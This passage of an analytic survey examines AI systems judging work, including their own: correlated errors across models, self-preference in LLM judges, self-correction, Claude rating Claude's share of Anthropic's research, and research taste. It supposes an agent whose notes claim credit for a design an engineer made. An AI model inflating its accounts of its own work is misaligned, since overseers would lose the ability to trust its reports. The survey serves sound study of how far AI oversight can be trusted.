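*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared such arrangements in 900 review sessions, using code and documents with planted errors. Fresh copies did best on code, and different models did best on documents. One review by a fresh copy and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, a larger share than two reviews by fresh copies found.

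The experiment can't show how much of that gain came from using a different model and how much from that model's skill at reviewing. It was also run only in Korean, and the automatic scoring may have given too little credit to reviews in English, which many of the fresh copies wrote. A bigger limitation is that the errors were planted. A model wouldn't necessarily overlook an error that someone else inserted into its work, so a different model may help more with the first model's own mistakes than these results suggest.

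### Shared errors

Suppose a system writes 100 iron reviews and 20 of them reach a wrong conclusion. A judge accepts all 80 correct reviews. If it misses a quarter of the wrong ones, it accepts 85 reviews, of which 5 (5.9%) are wrong. If it misses three quarters, because it shares the author's blind spots, it accepts 95 reviews, of which 15 (15.8%) are wrong. Without a judge, 20% would be wrong, so a judge with the author's blind spots helps very little.

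Repeating the check helps only if the misses are partly random. If each check missed a random quarter of the wrong reviews, two checks would leave an average of 1.25 and three about 0.3. If the judge misses the same 15 each time because it has learnt the same false belief, ten checks will still leave 15.

The same model might miss a quarter of the errors in other models' reviews and three quarters of the errors in its own. A team that tested it only on other models' work would not detect the higher miss rate on its own reviews.

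*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this difference for questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers collected from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written each answer. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were to judges in general, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high if the answer was its own.

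A judge that accepts 25% of other models' wrong answers accepts them at odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.32 gives an acceptance rate of 44%, and multiplying them by 8.53 gives 74%, close to the three quarters in the iron example. Medical images may be an especially hard case, because a model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again.

The judges didn't know whose answers they were reading, so none of this requires favouritism. A model that mistakes a shadow on a scan for a fracture will report a fracture when it answers and accept "fracture" as correct when it judges.

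### How often different models are wrong together

Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others. The models are old now, and a few of these questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

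*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, perhaps because the questions they still get wrong are the ones that mislead everybody. In one dataset, two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those.

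That was an extreme pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also takes account of how often two models fail on the same question:

wrong-answer agreement = pairings in which both give the same wrong answer / pairings in which at least one is wrong

If at least one of two models is wrong on 40 questions and they give the same wrong answer on 10 of them, their agreement is 0.25. For four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, agreement ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. Some models could therefore be much better than others as a second model to judge the work. But low agreement can mean either that the models fail on different questions or that one of them rarely fails.

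A panel of judges is a common remedy, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows how much correlated errors weaken it. Nine models classified 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

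Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between them. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never give the equivalent of three independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of judge, even when run at high effort. The judges may have learnt the same habits in training, or they may all have read the rubric too literally. The human raters may also have applied unwritten conventions. In that case, a clearer rubric would help more than another judge.

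*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It had models check long pieces of work by agents against lists of criteria. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. The errors may have been less alike partly because such work offers many more ways to go wrong than a multiple-choice question.

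The judges differed partly in strictness. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict judge and a lenient one rarely make the same error, because one rejects good work and the other accepts bad work. Requiring both to approve would catch more bad work but also reject more good work. A low overlap also doesn't mean that the judges are independent. If two independent judges each misjudged 10 of 100 items, on average about 19 items would be misjudged by at least one judge and one by both, an overlap of about 5%.

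### Self-correction

A model can revise its work as well as accept or reject it. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models did not improve, and sometimes did worse, when asked to review and correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

A model that is usually right has more to lose from revising than to gain. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On review, it fixes a quarter of its wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones. It gains 5 and loses 8, and ends up with 77. In general, revision helps only if:

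(1 − *p*) × *f* > *p* × *b*

Here *p* is the share of answers that were initially right, *f* is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and *b* is the share of right answers it breaks. At 80% accuracy, *f* has to be more than four times *b* for accuracy to improve. Outside feedback makes this much easier. If a program fails a test, the model can revise that program and leave the others alone.

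Developers later used rewards to train models on problems with checkable answers, and some of these models began to pause and check their reasoning without being told to. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that later analyses suggested most of this checking had little effect on the final answer.

Their own experiment tested whether a model that practises solving mathematics problems also gets better at checking its solutions. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, rewarding one version for solving problems and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. A program determined which solutions were right by comparing their final answers with a key. Half the solutions in each batch were right and half were wrong, so a model couldn't do well by always giving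 the same verdict.

Practice at solving problems did not reliably make the models better at checking solutions. The table shows how accurately each model judged solutions written by another model, which is easier to compare across versions than how accurately it judged its own.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
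| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

At the largest model size, the two kinds of training had almost the same effect, so the asymmetry may be a weakness of small models and may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

Training the models to check solutions also taught them to solve problems. On six sets of mathematics problems, the largest model averaged 38.4% when trained only to check, compared with 38.9% when trained to solve. Its solutions after training to check were about a quarter as long. The researchers think that a model which can detect when its solution is going wrong spends less effort on pointless checks.

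DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, applied a similar idea to proofs in ordinary prose, which have no final answer to compare with a key. DeepSeek first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored. It then rewarded the proof-writing model both for writing good proofs and for assessing its own proofs accurately, so that the model received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming a faulty proof was complete.

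Self-judgement can therefore be taught, which supports the premise that AI systems can tell good work from bad, including their own. But in both cases the teaching depended on a source of truth outside the model, either an answer key or experts' scores. To teach a system to judge its own iron reviews, someone would first have to establish which of them were wrong.

### Self-checks and confidence scores

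A self-check can help a person decide which answers to trust, even if it doesn't lead to a revision. But the probability a language model already gives to its answer can serve the same purpose with less computation, so an extra check is worthwhile only if it works better.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions, using five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. After a model chose an answer, Phalod asked it whether that answer was correct and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. The results show how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

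On difficult school science questions, the self-check raised the score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, while a distilled DeepSeek model fell from 0.614 to 0.494. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones.

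Small choices in the method also affected the results. For a smaller Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the self-check scored 0.548 with one wording and 0.620 with another, while probability alone scored 0.611. These comparisons all use a probability averaged over the length of the answer. Probability without that averaging was often more useful than the self-check and required no extra computation.

A likely explanation is that a second look can catch a slip, such as a missed step in an argument, but not a misconception, because the model still holds it. Phalod cautioned that the two sets of questions don't separate slips from misconceptions cleanly. To decide which iron reviews to send to a librarian, a team would have to compare the self-check with the plain probability on its own reviews.

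### Do judges favour their own work?

A system can overrate its own work without preferring it, if it makes the same errors when judging as it did when working. Self-preference is an additional tendency to rate its own work above equally good work by others. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that models better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more.

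Early studies of this kind didn't compare a model's preference for its own work with the true quality of that work. A model that writes the best summaries should prefer its own. Later researchers have tried to account for quality in several ways, and their results depend heavily on the method they used.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures how often a judge wrongly passes work that failed a criterion. A program can check each criterion, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. The paper divides the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. If a judge passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

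On the code benchmark, most of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there, but a disproportionate share of its few mistakes concerned its own code. This may be partly because a strong programmer's remaining bugs are hard for anyone to spot, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted after they controlled for difficulty. On criteria for following instructions, all but one of the ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so.

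The team also tested medical advice, where the criteria are more subjective and the reference was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than this panel did. Several judges, including Llama 4 Maverick with a ratio of 0.71, graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models. Combining judges reduced self-preference on the instruction-following tasks but did not eliminate it.

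Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric. But direct comparison worked best for judging stories in the experiments by Motwani and colleagues, so the most useful format for subjective work may also be the most prone to this bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, started from cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. Previous studies had counted every vote for the judge's answer in these cases as favouritism towards its own work. But a judge that got a hard question wrong may also struggle to recognise the right answer, and may be close to guessing.

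They therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and had the judge vote again:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing another model's inferior answer

If a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points, not 50.

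Roytburg and colleagues applied this to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier experimental designs. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For news summaries, which the original finding was based on, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose an inferior summary if it was their own than if another model had written it. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and each test had only 59 to 173 of them.

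The reduction varied widely by model and test. On mathematics the mean reduction was nearly 99%, but this includes several models whose self-preference became negative. Qwen2.5-72B kept 20 of its original 54 points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the larger Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B kept between 17 and 23 points. The researchers suggested that the models' writing style might explain the remaining preference. Another possible explanation is a false belief shared by author and judge, but the overall findings were similar when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists but dispute how much of it earlier studies found.

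In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge work that has no writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models', and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Most of these differences reflected the quality of the selections, since the other judges also tended to like strong selectors' choices. After the researchers adjusted for this and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

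The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed the effect. Hiding the author is therefore a simple precaution, although it does nothing about shared errors.

**Comparing every judge with every author.** The fourth approach reuses data from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, who had five models write descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between these descriptions and ones written by people. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, worked out what each combination of author and judge should produce if self-preference didn't exist:

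share choosing the model's text = overall average + author effect + judge effect + own-model premium

The author effect accounts for descriptions that every judge favors, and the judge effect accounts for some judges choosing model-written text more often than others do. The own-model premium is what remains after accounting for both effects when the same model is author and judge. The estimated premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so Żatuchin did not detect a premium. The study would probably have detected a premium of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3.

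The judges did share a preference for text written by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Replacing the judge with another of these models would have removed any self-preference, but not this much larger disagreement with people. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin disclosed running a company that could be affected by whether models share preferences.

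Żatuchin also applied the method to an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models chose between a retrieved passage and a generated one when answering questions. The premium was 14.8 points. But a model's passage tends to repeat claims the model would already make, so the experiment can't distinguish a model's preference for its own text from its agreement with the content.

That difference may explain part of the dispute. When GPT-5 judges whether its own code works, it can repeat the mistake that caused the bug, and its ratio was very large. Models choosing between descriptions of the same product, or between lists of story elements, have no such mistake to repeat, and the preference was too small to detect. If this is right, a team that has an AI system check its own iron reviews will gain little from hiding names and varying the style. The team needs to know how often the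 judge accepts that system's actual errors.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a prominent example of a model judging work by its own family. It is the source of the figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. The index uses six levels devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Raj explains the two most relevant levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

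IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at its figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude judge then assigned the automation levels.

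A separate judge doesn't have the investigator's context, but it may well share the investigator's blind spots. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that it designed an experiment, when an engineer had settled the design in conversation the day before. If the investigator believes the notes, the judge probably will too. The opposite error is also possible, since an engineer may write up work that Claude mostly did. Hiding the author's identity can't help, because the judge has to know what Claude did to rate it.

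The result also depends on where the judge draws the line between "collaborates" (AL3) and "leads" (AL4). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. If a tenth of that AL3 work belonged at AL4, the headline figure would be about 32%. If a quarter of the AL4 work belonged lower down, it would be under 20%. The rise from less than 1% in February is harder to attribute to where the line falls, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way.

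Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they could monitor figures like the 26%.

Those evaluators could rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often they chose a higher or lower level than Claude did. They would also need to report how often they disagreed with one another. After its own visit to Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and two careful people could easily disagree about whether an engineer was directing Claude or only supervising it.

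## Judging which ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in

Research taste is judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. Someone deciding what to study next has only ideas to assess, not finished work such as a proof, a program or a review of the evidence on iron.

A research question that nobody pursued usually yields no feedback, whereas an editor who picks the wrong draft can go back and read the others. Suppose a researcher has money for one trial. She could test whether iron helps tired people who aren't anaemic, or whether taking it every other day works as well as taking it daily. If she runs the first trial and finds nothing, she still doesn't know whether the second would have been a better use of the money.

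AI companies seem to have left these decisions to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a May 2026 METR risk report that found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Informal reliance would be harder to detect. A researcher who asks a model for ten ideas and picks one still makes the decision, but only from options the model chose.

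*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Researchers have much better evidence about how well AI systems design experiments than about how well they pick problems.

### Proposing experiments and ranking them

Kanke got around the lack of feedback by running every experiment that agents proposed, including those they ranked last. The study worked like this:

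1. An agent read a recent paper on language processing, with its code, and searched the literature.
2. It proposed five small experiments. Each had a hypothesis and a threshold that one number had to pass.
3. It gave the probability that each experiment would pass, and ranked the five by how worth pursuing they were.
4. A separate model carried out each experiment, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor.
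5. Three AI auditors judged whether the experiment had followed its plan and was valid, and rated its research value from 0 to 3.

Six models worked on seven papers, once as a single agent and once as a team. They proposed 415 experiments, and all but three ran to completion. The AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. On average, about three in five experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

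Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. Those 73 were 18% of everything the agents proposed. Of the experiments that ran, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the larger models began with the same check of an argument in its appendix. Teams cost over 50% more than single agents, and their proposals were not measurably better.

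The rankings were less impressive than the proposals. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But it did only 3 percentage points better than the experiment the agent wrote first (95% interval −8 to 15), so the study doesn't show a useful advantage, though it doesn't rule one out. In 47% of sets, the agent ranked the experiment it wrote first at the top. The experiments that agents wrote first tended to be the obvious ones. When the models listed follow-up experiments from the paper alone, their lists included 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first and 35% of those they wrote fifth.

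Even the 38% may overstate how well the agents choose. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and two of the three were among the models being tested. If agents and auditors both favour safe next steps, they will agree even where a good researcher would choose differently. Kanke had no human ratings to compare them with. In a check of the auditors, another model planted a defect in copies of ten completed experiments. The auditors caught eight of the ten and flagged none of the originals. This is some evidence that they can spot a broken experiment, but the check didn't test whether they can recognise a valuable one.

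Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. The agents scored 0.192. Always forecasting the pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict which experiments would pass. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, did about as well, so reading the code and the literature had not measurably improved the agents' predictions.

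An experiment can also be worth running even if it misses its threshold. Four agents tested the same hypothesis for one paper, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of the agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. Of all the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, reviewers found half informative. Rewarding agents for experiments that pass would therefore probably teach them to set low thresholds.

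### Agreement with human researchers

Most studies can't run every idea, so many compare a model's choices with people's choices. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps for a project. One step in each pair was the authors' own recommendation from the project's paper, and the other came from a similar paper.

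Each model saw every pair in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random choices. They chose the other direction both times in another 15.0% to 36.2%, so many of their disagreements with the authors were stable preferences. A crude rule that picks the direction closer in meaning to the project description would have picked the authors' direction in 80% of pairs.

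In a small pilot, people chose the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers, or 61%. They saw each pair in only one order. When each order is counted separately, the models chose the authors' direction roughly 54% to 76% of the time. The comparison is loose because people answered only 23 of the pairs, but it gives no sign that they were better than the models. Researchers may differ a lot in taste, and authors may also recommend directions they don't intend to pursue.

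Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used a whole research community as the reference instead of one paper's authors. They gave agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers published in 2026. One model split each idea into parts, such as the problem, the motivation and the approach, and another judged which parts matched. Matches on parts that rarely agree, such as the research plan, counted for more.

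Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against each other, since human papers seldom match one another either. In the area of machine learning systems, the human papers scored 13.56% and one set of proposals by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.99%, or about 15% of the human level. Across all models and areas, the proposals reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little.

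The agents were better at finding a community's topics than its approaches. For example, a 2026 paper and a proposal both dealt with models that must adapt to a changing environment without forgetting what they had learnt. The paper trained small additions to the network, while the proposal kept the network unchanged and had it look up stored observations.

Matching the community is a doubtful measure of taste, since a good idea might match nobody's. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas but wrote the proposals that experts rated lowest. The expert review is therefore better evidence. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which:

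| Rating out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

Proposals that matched no 2026 paper scored lower on expected success than those that matched one (46.6 compared with 54.2). This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals weren't good ideas that people had overlooked.

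But the comparison favours the human researchers. Their published papers leave out the ideas they tried and abandoned. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores. Most of the models were small or mid-range. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though not on expected success, so a flagship model might do considerably better than the models' average scores.

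### Finding a question and knowing whether it is new

In these studies, people had already chosen the paper or the field. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had the agent choose the question. The agent wrote at least twelve candidate questions and discarded those that failed certain checks, such as questions whose answers followed from the definitions. It then got a critique from another model and chose a question using its own scores.

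Fujimura began with 13 development runs and found that one or two sentences in the instructions seemed to determine what the agent asked about. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one of these runs, 7 of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's computing resources. Fujimura then replaced the field with a suggestion to look for societal problems using open data. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems, and the agent studied PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in drinking water.

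Fujimura changed other instructions too, so these weren't controlled experiments. Still, the person influenced the question much more than "the AI chose it" suggests. Funding bodies also steer researchers with a few sentences, but researchers bring different backgrounds to the same call for proposals. By contrast, two of Fujimura's runs with similar instructions produced seven pairs of matching candidates, although neither run could see the other.

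After fixing the instructions, Fujimura reported five consecutive runs without leaving any out. In each, the agent went from choosing a question to revising a paper with no research advice from a person. Outside AI models reviewed the papers and judged them to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop, but their judgments are little evidence of whether experts would find the questions worth asking.

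An agent that picks its own questions also has to check whether someone has already answered them. A novelty check can fail by approving old ideas or rejecting new ones. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors. They had a model disguise 95 published papers as 380 new proposals, and put each original in a small collection of papers for the check to search. They also collected 400 AI-written ideas that weren't in the earlier literature but had at least one contribution that researchers later published.

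Among the existing checks, those that caught the most old work also tended to reject the most ideas that researchers later pursued. One reason is that they judge a proposal as a whole, although most good papers combine old and new contributions. Liu and colleagues' alternative, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 to 1. It sorts these ratings from highest to lowest and gives each half the weight of the one before:

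coverage = (*e*₁ + ½*e*₂ + ¼*e*₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

If the three closest earlier claims score 1, 0.5 and 0, the coverage is 1.25 / 1.75 = 0.71, and the claim's novelty is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. A stronger model then reads the claims and their matches and accepts or rejects the proposal.

ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguised papers and rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that researchers later carried out. The same judge without the claim-by-claim evidence rejected 11.8% of those ideas. But the original paper was always in the small collection, whereas a real search may not find it. In Kanke's study, two AI judges did search the literature, and they often disagreed. One rated 387 of the 415 experiments as distinct from earlier work, and the other rated 298 as distinct.

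### Choosing the next step

Researchers exercise much of their taste in small decisions during a project, such as what to try after a surprising result. Anthropic tested how well models make such decisions, using its own researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Anthropic reported that the judge preferred the model's step in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out five months later.

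Anthropic chose these moments because the person had gone wrong, so a model could win by suggesting almost anything sensible. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when the person is about to go wrong and 20% when they aren't. Following the model every time would then give the better step more often than not only if the person was about to go wrong in over 68% of moments. A model that could recognize when the person was about to go wrong would be much more useful, but this test doesn't measure that ability.

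The other problem is that the judge may favour suggestions from its own family of models. It also had information about where the person's step led, but not about where the model's would have led, because nobody took it. This favours the model when the person's step led to a detour and the person when it worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models were tested on the same moments.

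TasteVal avoids the missing outcome by running the experiments that a model asks for. The model under test never writes the code. It describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the results and designs the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts the same eight tasks in AI development, with the same coding agent and up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. They then compared how much computing each needed to reach the same score:

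compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model with that multiplier would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The expert figure was the best of at least two attempts per task, which makes the result more impressive. The model's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

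Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had labelled contained an invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. TasteVal shows that a model can have better judgement about experiments than experts do when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it.

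### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Reading an idea is often a poor way to judge it. In a study involving more than 100 language-processing researchers, Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), they had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds. Kanke reports that the advantage of the model's ideas disappeared once people could see the results.

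An idea can sound new because it ignores a practical difficulty that stopped others from trying it. This fits the expert ratings in IdeaTaste, where the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success. An AI judge may do little to filter out such ideas. Kanke cites other studies in which models were strongly biased towards approving unsound proposals and predicted experts' preferences between proposals only partially or little better than chance.

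Deciding whether the evidence is good enough at the end of a project also takes judgement. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which reports two case studies. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kanke cites the study as an example of weak judgement about when evidence is sufficient. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an agent can carry out every step and still produce a result that experts reject.

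### Scale or feedback

Research taste might be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire as developers scale them up. Anthropic suggested this in June 2026, comparing taste to the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Or taste may depend on feedback that current training doesn't supply. Training by reward needs a score, and nobody can score a question that no one has pursued. Published papers don't provide enough of this feedback, since they mostly record ideas that worked. Anthropic accepted that scaling up training might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

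TasteVal is the best evidence for scale. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. However, the quality of their final results, measured relative to the experts' results, doubled every 14.6 months and didn't speed up. When scores are rising slowly, a small gain in quality can save many hours, so the multiplier may exaggerate how fast taste is improving.

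Jaffe and Sherburn also tried hiding the score on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. If the drops are real, models rely on feedback. But Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score and about nine times as efficient without it, so its advantage doesn't seem to come only from being better at improving a visible score. People still chose the problem in both versions.

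Developers can also create some of the missing feedback. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. Training raised its accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%. Random guessing would get 50%, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer, but the final accuracy is still well above chance.

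This works because someone can try both ideas. In Kanke's study, proposing and running a single agent's five experiments cost about $15 on average, so a developer could afford thousands. The researcher with money for one iron trial can't run both, and either would take months to produce a result. So whichever explanation is right, I expect models to develop good taste in small computer experiments well before they can be trusted to choose between clinical trials.

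In TasteVal, models decided how to use a limited amount of computing, but on a problem that someone else had chosen. Kanke's agents chose what to test and ranked their experiments, but every experiment ran regardless of rank, so the rankings didn't affect spending. Kanke proposes a further study in which an agent would divide a fixed sum among its own experiments and could change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same sum for comparison.

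## Writing the standards by which work is judged

A team that compares iron reviews has to decide what makes one review better than another. An AI system could apply a criterion the team has written, make a vague one precise, or adopt one that nobody gave it.

If the team requires every claim about tiredness to cite a randomised trial, a system that checks the citations is applying that criterion. Ought's iron procedure also requires an acceptable risk of bias but doesn't define "acceptable". A system that reads this as "no more than 20% of participants dropped out" has made the criterion precise. If the team asked only about iron levels in the blood, and the system decides that a good review must also cover tiredness, it has adopted a new criterion and, in Wiggins's framework, changed *E*.

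A system can also change the standard by accident while making it precise. If every trial that measured tiredness lost a quarter of its participants, the 20% limit on dropouts would exclude all those trials. The review would again cover only iron levels, even though nobody had decided that tiredness didn't matter.

AI judges don't always apply even a clear criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of each criterion while leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers from a Llama model. The paper counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, which seems too strict. If "advises taking iron" becomes "advises against taking iron", an answer that gives no advice about iron fails both versions, so the verdict should stay the same.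 Still, rates this low suggest that the judge often relied on its general impression of the answer, which would leave whoever writes the criteria with little control over the verdicts.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed criteria tended to make AI judges more consistent when the wording of the prompt changed. But a consistent judge can still apply the wrong standard, such as measuring blood iron instead of tiredness.

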